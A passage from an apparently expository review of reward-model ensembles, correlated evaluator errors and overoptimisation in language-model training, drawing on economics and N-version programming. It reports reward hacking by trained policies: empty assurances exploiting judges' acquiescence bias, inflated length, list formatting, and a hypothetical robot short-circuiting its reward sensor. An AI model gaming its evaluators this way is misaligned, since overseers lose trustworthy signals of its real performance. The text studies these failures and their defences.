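Which rule works best depends on the kind of error. Recall the case of choosing the best of 100 candidates, where a perfect evaluator finds one with an expected quality of 2.51. Suppose designers now use five evaluators with independent errors. In one version each has normal errors as large as the differences in quality, and in the other each has its own bug that adds 10 points to 1 per cent of candidates:

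| Rule | Quality with normal errors | Quality with rare bugs |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Mean of five | 2.29 | 1.61 |
| Worst score of five | about 2.15 | 2.51 |

Averaging the scores handles ordinary noise better than taking the worst score, but it is much less effective against the bugs. It cuts each bonus from 10 points to 2, while about five times as many candidates receive one. Taking the worst score removes the bugs' effect almost completely, because a candidate benefits only if it triggers all five bugs.

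When errors are normally distributed, most of the gain comes from the first few evaluators. The quality of the chosen candidate rises from 1.77 with one evaluator to 2.05 with two and 2.24 with four, but only to 2.39 with ten.

### The first test on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of whether ensembles, which are combinations of several reward models, prevent overoptimisation in language models. It followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

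The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. The gold model chose the better of two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. Human raters often disagree about a quarter of such pairs or more, so the researchers also made a second version of the data with 25 per cent of the choices reversed. They then trained five small reward models on the same choices, starting from the same pretrained language model. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that produces the score.

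Coste and colleagues optimised the policy against each reward model alone and against three combinations of the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a variance penalty. They used either best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 candidates per instruction, or 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In best-of-n selection with reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean data and 75 per cent with the noisy data. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation on the noisy data, but using the worst score or penalising variance did not. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. The next table gives the share of comparisons, judged by the gold model, in which the ensemble's responses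 beat those from a single reward model when all the reward models were trained on the noisy data.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n selection, averaging alone gave most of the benefit. In PPO the penalty mattered much more, and the mean of the smallest reward models was hardly better than a single model. One likely reason is that PPO changes the policy, which can move towards responses that one member of the ensemble overrates. Disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean on noisy data, but only about 20 per cent when the penalty was added.

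PPO also needed a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Without one, taking the worst score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it performed worse. The ensembles with the small KL penalty stayed stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

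Combining four or five reward models worked about equally well, and noticeably better than combining three. Choosing the best single model instead would have been difficult. In one set of five, the model with the worst held-out loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with better losses did.

The experiment is good evidence that combining reward models removes errors caused by chance in a single training run. It is weaker evidence about other errors, because all five members learned from the same data, including the same reversed choices. The gold model also judged the responses, so the results do not show whether people would have preferred those responses.

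### Repeating the test

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, repeated the basic finding with small reward models trained only on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a single language model produced to represent each response. They trained and evaluated 12,000 of these reward models in under a day without graphics processors. Averaging ten models worked better than using one, but the gain shrank when only about 5 per cent of the preference labels were wrong. This would be expected if averaging mainly removes noise, since accurate labels leave less noise to remove.

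A test with larger models was less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against ensembles of four reward models, using either the worst score or the variance penalty. Overoptimisation persisted with the ensembles, as measured with a gold model based on Llama3-8B.

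The researchers blame responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. They labelled a response unsupported if it contained a word or word fragment that was unexpected at that point, given the training data. A reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the policy's responses were supported, but on only 58.1 per cent when they were not. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. If every member of an ensemble overrates them, none of the scores reveals the mistake. The subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives the general finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

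Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried combining language-model judges on school mathematics. They trained a four-billion-parameter model without reference answers. For each solution, a judge answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model judged its own work, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of empty assurances and repetitions of the final answer.

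Averaging the rewards from four judges, the model itself and three from other families, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The rewards were averaged as logarithms, which penalises a single low score more than an ordinary average does. If three judges give a solution a 99 per cent chance of being right and the fourth gives it 1 per cent, the ordinary average is about 75 per cent, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a score of 31 per cent. The policy avoided this penalty by finding patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed. Showing the judge the right answer for just 1 per cent of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

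These failures are consistent with the mathematics of averaging, because averaging reward models can remove only the errors that vary from one model to another. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the intended reward on the starting model's outputs, the gains from optimising it carry over to the intended reward. It also derives how quickly averaging reward models, for example from different training runs, brings the proxy closer to the intended reward.

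### Cheaper ensembles

An ordinary ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every response. Several methods reduce the computation by sharing or merging parts of the models.

Sun and colleagues' small reward models share a backbone, so one large network processes the text and only the final scoring parts differ. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) goes further by putting four overlapping reward models inside one network, each with a different set of connections switched off. The paper used this for simulated movement tasks and cites earlier work in which the method often performed about as well as separate models.

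In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues fine-tune several reward models and average their weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay close enough that weights between theirs also work well, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally give nonsense. Google used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, according to *(논문 요약) Gemma 3 Technical Report (Paper)*, a Korean summary of the technical report.

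Merging several reward models into one leaves a single score, so designers can no longer see whether the models disagreed, take the worst score, or apply a variance penalty. Merging also keeps whatever the models had in common, including biases. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a weight-averaged reward model in a setting where reward models preferred biased answers, and training still amplified the bias.

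*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges parts of a single reward model instead of separate models. It makes eight copies, called experts, of some of the model's layers. One expert is always active, and the model learns which of the other seven to use for each piece of text. After training, the method averages the eight experts into one, giving the always-active expert three quarters of the weight. In PPO, reward models built this way generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four models or a weight-averaged model, if at least four of the optional experts had been active at a time during training. The gold scores still fell after their peak but stayed well above those from an ordinary reward model.

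All the reward models in that comparison were weak. On one set of human preferences, the ordinary model chose the preferred response in 44.6 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The mean of four models reached 55.0 per cent and the best merged model 57.6 per cent. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking, so it may have missed some of their errors.

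### The cost to unusual good work

Using the worst score or a variance penalty treats disagreement as a sign of error. But evaluators may also disagree because a response is good in a way that only some of them recognise, as with the excellent answer in the earlier example. Under the variance penalty, the only evaluator to recognise good work can even lower the reward by raising its score. With λ = 0.5, this happens once its score is more than one point above the average.

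Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a further reason to doubt the penalty. Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of a part common to all k evaluators, with variance C, and an independent part of its own, with variance U. Then

variance of the average's error = C + U/k

expected disagreement = U(k − 1)/k

With five evaluators, C = 0 and U = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8, but the variance of the average's error is only 0.2. The penalty therefore responds mainly to errors that averaging has already reduced. If C is large and U is small, the evaluators agree, but the average is still unreliable.

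Disagreement between evaluators remains useful when errors are rare but very large, because a single mistake can then dominate the average. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that using the worst score can sacrifice performance, but in their PPO experiments neither this method nor the variance penalty did worse overall than a single reward model. However, their results do not show exceptional answers separately, and an average over ordinary instructions may hide losses on a few of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the cautious approach further by training against an adversarially chosen reward instead of a fixed set of evaluators. It reports better worst-case performance than an earlier method, which is the goal of such training, but a designer may care more about typical or exceptional results.

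Some methods make the penalty more selective. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-n selection by lowering the scores of responses that are atypical for the model. This works as long as the penalty is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. Dai and colleagues instead give the lowest possible value to any step that the reward model's training data does not support, and leave all other values unchanged. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy then improves until it is the best policy that uses only supported steps. In their experiments, this method avoided the overoptimisation they saw with ensembles.

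Both methods protect good answers that resemble the training data, but an excellent answer that differs from it still loses reward, and under the method of Dai and colleagues it loses as much as possible. This penalty may be reasonable when nobody can check unfamiliar answers, since the reward model judges them little better than chance. When someone can check them, designers can send the disputed answers to a slower, more reliable evaluator instead of marking them down.

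## Errors that evaluators share

Sending disputed answers to a better evaluator helps only when the evaluators disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they all make. Most of the calculations so far are based on the assumption that evaluators err independently. When they don't, adding a second or a tenth evaluator reduces the error much less.

### How correlation limits an average

From here on, J is the number of evaluators instead of Youden's index, and ρ without a plus or minus sign is the correlation between two evaluators' errors. ρ is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. It differs from the correlation between scores, because two excellent judges give similar scores by following the quality of the work, even if their errors are unrelated.

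Suppose each evaluator's error has variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation over all pairs. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by J, which divides its variance by J²:

variance of the average's error = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²)/J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/J, and with ρ = 1 it stays at σ² however many evaluators there are. In between, adding evaluators brings the variance down towards ρσ² but never below it. The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally accurate:

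effective number = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth 1.8 independent ones and a million are worth 2.

The next table returns to choosing the best of 100 candidates, with normal errors as large as the differences in quality. It gives the expected quality of the candidate with the highest average score:

| Correlation of errors | 1 evaluator | 4 evaluators | 10 evaluators | Limit for any number |
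|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 2.51 |
| 0.2 | 1.77 | 2.12 | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

Shared bugs do more damage than shared noise. When five evaluators each had their own rare bug, taking the lowest score raised the expected quality from 1.09 to 2.51. If all five have the same bug, it inflates the lowest score too, and the expected quality stays at 1.09.

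Correlations between pairs of evaluators also don't determine how often all the evaluators fail together, which a designer who requires unanimous approval needs to know. Suppose each of three evaluators accepts 10 per cent of worthless responses, and each pair accepts 1 per cent in common, as independent evaluators would. If all three were fully independent, they would all accept 0.1 per cent. But the three pairs might overlap on the same responses, so that all three accept 1 per cent, or there might be no response that all three accept. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 result in which Chen makes the same point about groups of language models.

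### What disagreement cannot detect

If no evaluator is consistently harsher or more lenient than the others, the earlier formula for expected disagreement becomes

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

This is the part of a typical evaluator's error that averaging removes. It and the variance of the average's error add up to exactly σ², but someone who sees only the scores doesn't know σ², and so can't find the variance of the average's error by subtraction.

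Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can find it either. Let q be the true quality of a response and e_j the error of evaluator j. Choose any quantity h that varies from response to response, add it to the quality and subtract it from every error:

score = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h)

Comparing evaluators' scores can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every evaluator scores long essays two points higher than short ones. Long essays may really be two points better, or they may be no better and every evaluator overrates length. The scores would be the same in both cases, and so would their averages and disagreements. Adding another evaluator that scores the same way wouldn't help tell the two cases apart.

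To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs either an assumption about the errors or a measure of quality from outside the group, called an anchor. An expert's grade or a test with known answers could serve as an anchor.

An anchor has its own errors, which look just like an error that all the evaluators share. If the error in the evaluators' average has a variance of 0.2 and the anchor's error has a variance of 0.5, the difference between the average and the anchor has a variance of 0.7, so the evaluators look much worse than they are. Two anchors solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors. The designer subtracts each anchor's score from the average and takes the covariance of the two differences, which is 0.2 because the anchors' errors drop out. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the anchors work in different ways, as an exact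 verifier and a separate judge do.

Good anchors are hard to find where designers most need them. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned anchors from different model families. The anchors' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics, where an answer key exists anyway, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use 80 pairs of responses to certify an upper limit on the shared error, but the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

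### When cross-checking is enough

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, found a similar limit for an agent that learns from a single source of reward. In their model, the reward an agent observes in a state may differ from the state's true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

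If any corruption is possible, then for every world there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Therefore, no agent can have a worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible agent.

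Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with at most two corrupt states and plentiful good rewards, where an agent that accounts for possible corruption still does almost as badly as possible. The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation against which to check a falsely high reading.

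It does help if the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If each state gives a reading only for itself, and the readings are 0 and 1, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). If each state instead gives readings for both states, and both give (0, 1), the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

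The general theorem gives two conditions, either of which is enough to learn a state's true reward:

- The agent can observe the reward from a state known to be safe.
- The agent can observe the reward from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt, so that a majority is always right.

The same reasoning applies to a group of evaluators if each one counts as a separate view of the response. With nine evaluators, a majority vote is always right if no more than four are ever wrong about the same response. Their errors don't have to be independent, but a shared error can easily make five or more of them wrong at once. A source known to be safe gives the right answer even if all the others are wrong. Everitt and colleagues suggest careful human evaluation as such a source, once the agent is back in the laboratory, although they note that their assumptions fit faulty sensors better than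 biased human judgement.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers argued about shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, dating from 1978, several people write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions give. The method was expected to be highly reliable, on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

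Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

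Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests that eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found every kind of shared fault at both universities, so a common teacher was not the cause. They thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, or that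 testing might remove one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions.

Proponents of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's work, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, which covered one small problem, they concluded only that voting may give less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts.

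Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 passed the acceptance tests. Shape of Code compares the joint failures with what independence would predict:

| Programs | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
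| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' totals are almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that the mistakes came from how the agents understood the task. All the programs in both experiments followed the same specification, so its wording may have misled several authors in the same way. Voting among the agents' programs was still more reliable on average than using a single program, as expected from the variance formula when errors are only partly shared.

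### Reward models with different seeds

Reward models may have much more in common than these programs did. The five that Coste and colleagues trained started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested whether reward models differ more when each is pretrained separately.

In one study, researchers pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using a different random seed each time to set the starting weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned every model five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretrainings each picked the best of 16 responses, they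 chose different ones more than half the time.

Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors than those pretrained separately. When one reward model chose the best of several responses, others from the same run scored its choice higher than models from different runs did. An ensemble therefore gained more when its members were pretrained separately than when they were only fine-tuned separately. In one summarisation test with the largest reward models, responses chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original policy 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble of five raised this to 87.3 per cent if its members shared a pretraining run and to 90 per cent if they didn't.

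In reinforcement learning, separately pretrained ensembles also led to overoptimisation least often. But some tricks worked on every member:

- Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists. In the preference data, only about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them.
- Policies trained to summarise well doubled the length of their summaries and copied much longer passages from the source.
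- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data. Training moves the policy far from that data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Pretraining the members separately doesn't prevent this, because they all learn what people want from the same preferences.

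The study's own measurements also had a shared-error problem. Its main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the other reward models. A second judge, not trained on those preferences, found more reward hacking.

### Judges from different companies

Evaluators can share errors even when they are models from several companies, chosen to get different training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent.

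Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models that err would agree more often than random choice predicts. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models agree on an answer marked wrong. But these explanations don't help a designer much, since several judges might accept the same plausible wrong answer.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

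A model that grades another model marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. In training, such a judge would reward mistakes the policy already tends to make, so the policy would get undeserved reward without having to find a way to trick the judge.

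*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

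The table adds a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a test of choosing the more plausible explanation (AlphaNLI), and a test of choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench). The last column is what Kohli predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates:

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
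| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without reference answers. On the main test, the average judge scored about 67.5 per cent, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so even Everitt and colleagues' condition for a majority vote is far from met. Unanimity was also weak evidence that an answer was right. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

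Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent.

Many of these items are ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels were worth between four and six votes.

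### Persuading four judges at once

The studies by Kohli and by Kim and colleagues used fixed questions. In the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, training ran long enough that the policy could learn to exploit mistakes the four judges shared, and averaging their verdicts failed to prevent a collapse.

For a single judge, the policy wrote empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts think these exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. They asked all four judges the same question, so averaging the scores would not have removed a shared tendency to say yes.

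Nothing in the rewards revealed the collapse, and only the answer key showed it. This is the identification limit in practice.

The remedy that worked was an outside check, in which the judge saw the right answers to some of the problems. With answers to 1 per cent of the problems, accuracy still declined slightly, but with 10 per cent it stayed stable. So few answers may have been enough partly because the reward was logarithmic. A judge without the answer might give a persuasive wrong solution a 99 per cent chance of being right, for a reward of −0.01, while a judge with the answer might give it 1 per cent, for a reward of −4.6. If the judge has the answer to one problem in a hundred, this lowers the average reward by about 0.046, slightly more than the 0.041 a policy gains by raising a judge's confidence from 95 to 99 per cent. With a yes-or-no reward, the judge might need answers to more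 of the problems.

### Making evaluators less alike

Different training data helps. Separate pretraining helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' work, but only by a few percentage points, and the most conspicuous tricks remained. Better evaluators may also be more alike, if the pattern Kim and colleagues found holds for judging, but that would not make them a worse choice. With many evaluators, the variance left in the average is ρσ², the correlation between their errors times each evaluator's error variance. If each evaluator's error variance falls from 1 to 0.5 while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the remaining variance still falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

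A verifier and a judge should share fewer errors than two judges built on different models, because they use different methods. Confident wording does not affect a program that runs code against tests, and a judge that reads the code may notice a case that the tests leave out. But Kohli's panel contained only language models, and Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better. A verifier and a judge can still share an error if both work from the same wrong answer key or incomplete description.

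Knight and Leveson recommended the approach that hardware engineers take with redundant parts. The engineers look for failures that the parts have in common and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. For a reward, this would mean collecting wrong responses that every evaluator accepts and then adding a check that catches them.

More sophisticated ways of weighting the evaluators have helped little so far. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and tried an established method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed 21 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

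A newer method, CARE, tries to model the shared errors directly. It assumes that scores depend on both true quality and hidden confounders, which are other influences, such as length, that affect several judges at once. According to Kohli, its developers reported up to 25 per cent less error in the combined scores. Such a method must assume which hidden factor is quality, because the scores alone are not enough to identify it.

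Afrin and Shihab compared CARE with five other rules for combining judges' scores, using 120 school mathematics problems. Five judges scored 32 candidate solutions to each problem, and about 44 problems had a correct solution among the candidates. The plain average picked a correct solution for 12 problems, CARE for 11 and the best of the other rules for 13. Every rule therefore picked a wrong solution for most of the problems that had a correct one, and the differences between these three are too small to show which rule is best.

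These comparisons all used fixed sets of responses, and few studies have tested such remedies in training. Afrin and Shihab ran a small training pilot with three random seeds, but it could neither show a benefit nor rule one out. Gupta and Joshi observe that researchers have tested most remedies for verifier errors against only one kind of error. Correlations between evaluators can also change as the policy changes. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the reward models' rankings agreed less and less as training went on, though every model in the ensemble still favoured long summaries.

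## Evaluators that look at different things

Averaging couldn't stop Eisenstein's reward models from favouring long summaries, because every model in the ensemble had learned to prefer them. Nor can averaging correct for something that every evaluator ignores. If five judges mark essays only for spelling, none of them will deduct points for a false claim, however carefully they mark. An evaluator with a different criterion, such as factual accuracy, can catch errors the others miss.

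### Three activities and three measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

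Suppose a teacher divides effort among teaching basic skills, teaching reasoning and leaking answers. The true value to the school of a unit of effort on each is v = (1, 1, 0). The test score is (1, 0, 1), because it rises with basic skills and leaked answers but not with reasoning. The school can add an essay mark, (0, 1, 0), and an audit that deducts points for leaking, (0, 0, −1).

The cosine of the angle between a reward m and the true value v measures how closely they agree:

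cos θ = (m · v) / (|m| |v|)

It is 1 when the reward values the activities in the right proportions and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Reward | Points per unit of effort | Cosine | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | (1, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 25% |
| Test score and essay mark | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 | 67% |
| Test score, essay mark and audit | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column comes from a simple model. Suppose the teacher's effort costs half the sum of the squares of the three amounts, and the school pays b for each point. The teacher does best by choosing effort b × m. A higher b makes the teacher work harder but doesn't change how the teacher divides the effort. The value of the work minus its cost is b(m · v) − b²|m|²/2. With the best choice of b, this is |v|² cos² θ / 2. A perfect reward would give |v|²/2, so the school gets a share cos² θ of the possible gain.

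A more accurate test of the same kind, or an average of ten such tests, is still (1, 0, 1), so the school still gets at most 25 per cent. The essay mark raises that limit because it rewards something the test omits.

In general, a set of measures m₁, …, m_K can reproduce the true value exactly if there are weights w₁, …, w_K such that

v = w₁m₁ + … + w_K m_K

In this example all three weights are 1. Any three measures would be enough for three activities, as long as none is a weighted sum of the other two.

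The weights matter even when the set of evaluators is incomplete. With only the test and the essay mark, equal weights give a cosine of 0.82. Halving the weight on the test raises it to 0.87, because the test also rewards leaking. But finding the best weights requires knowing the true value of each activity, which designers often can't write down.

Someone must also know that the activity exists. Suppose teachers discover a fourth activity, keeping weak students at home on test day, which raises the score but is worth nothing. The three measures together now give (1, 1, 0, 1), and the cosine falls back to 0.82. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe the opposite case, in which the reward omits something valuable.

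### What economists found about incomplete measures

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Holmstrom and Milgrom later worked out what an employer should do when it can't measure B at all.

Their example is a building contractor who divides time between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. The contractor's costs depend only on the total time worked, and he or she is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Both kinds of effort add value, but the job is worth nothing without some attention to the unmeasured qualities. Under these assumptions, the best contract with pay linear in measured performance is a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

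Any bonus for punctuality means that an hour spent on it pays more than an hour spent on anything else, so the contractor spends no time on the unmeasured qualities. A contractor paid a fixed wage has no reason to prefer one use of time to another and can follow the homeowner's wishes.

The result depends on how strongly the activities compete. Suppose each extra unit of effort on test preparation displaces k units of effort on teaching reasoning, which nobody measures. If the test is free of noise, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best incentive reduces to

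incentive for basic skills = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on reasoning. If both equal 1 and k is 0.5, the incentive should be half the value of basic skills. If the two activities help each other and k is −0.5, it should be one and a half times that value. If k is above 1, the formula gives a negative incentive for something the school wants.

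A constant reward in training is roughly like a fixed wage. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from it and keeps whatever it learned earlier. If designers can measure only half of what matters in a task, and the two halves trade off against each other, leaving the task out of training may be better than rewarding the measurable half.

Feltham and Xie (1994) later analysed measures that don't perfectly reflect an employee's contribution to the firm's value, a fault they called incongruity. They studied how a firm can combine several measures to reduce both this distortion and the risk that noisy measures impose on the employee. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk.

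In the teacher model, each appears as a separate factor. If the combined measure has noise of variance σ² and the teacher's aversion to risk is r, then

share of possible gain = cos² θ × |m|² / (|m|² + rσ²)

Reducing an evaluator's noise brings the second factor closer to 1 but does not change cos² θ, so a less noisy evaluator cannot make up for a missing criterion.

The formula also accounts for the noise that an extra measure adds. If each measure adds independent noise with rσ² = 1, the shares in the table become 17, 40 and 40 per cent. The audit still removes the credit for leaking, but with equal weights its own noise cancels the benefit. With the best weights, the audit would raise the share only from 42 to 45 per cent. Noise also slows a policy's learning, though a policy in training isn't averse to risk as a teacher is.

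### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric turns this idea into a reward for language models. Mahmoud and colleagues give the usual formula for the reward, which also covers undesirable criteria:

(weights of desirable criteria that hold + weights of undesirable criteria that do not hold) / (sum of all weights)

with every weight taken as positive. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause and 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and has a criterion worth 4 points for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the cause, doesn't mention seeing a doctor and recommends no unsafe dose scores (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. An empty answer scores 4/12 = 0.33, because it also avoids the unsafe dose.

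Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a checklist judge scored lower than specialised reward models on the RewardBench test but trained better policies. This may be because a list of separate requirements covers more of what matters than a single learned quality score, though the methods also differed in other ways.

Whether a rubric is based on a reference answer also matters. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained with rubrics based on one scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without one. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

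Wrong criteria do much more harm than missing ones. When researchers negated a rubric's criteria, the trained model's score fell from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas incomplete rubrics lowered performance gradually. In the teacher example, a negated reward has a cosine of −1 with the true value, but a reward that omits one of the two valuable activities still has a cosine of 0.71.

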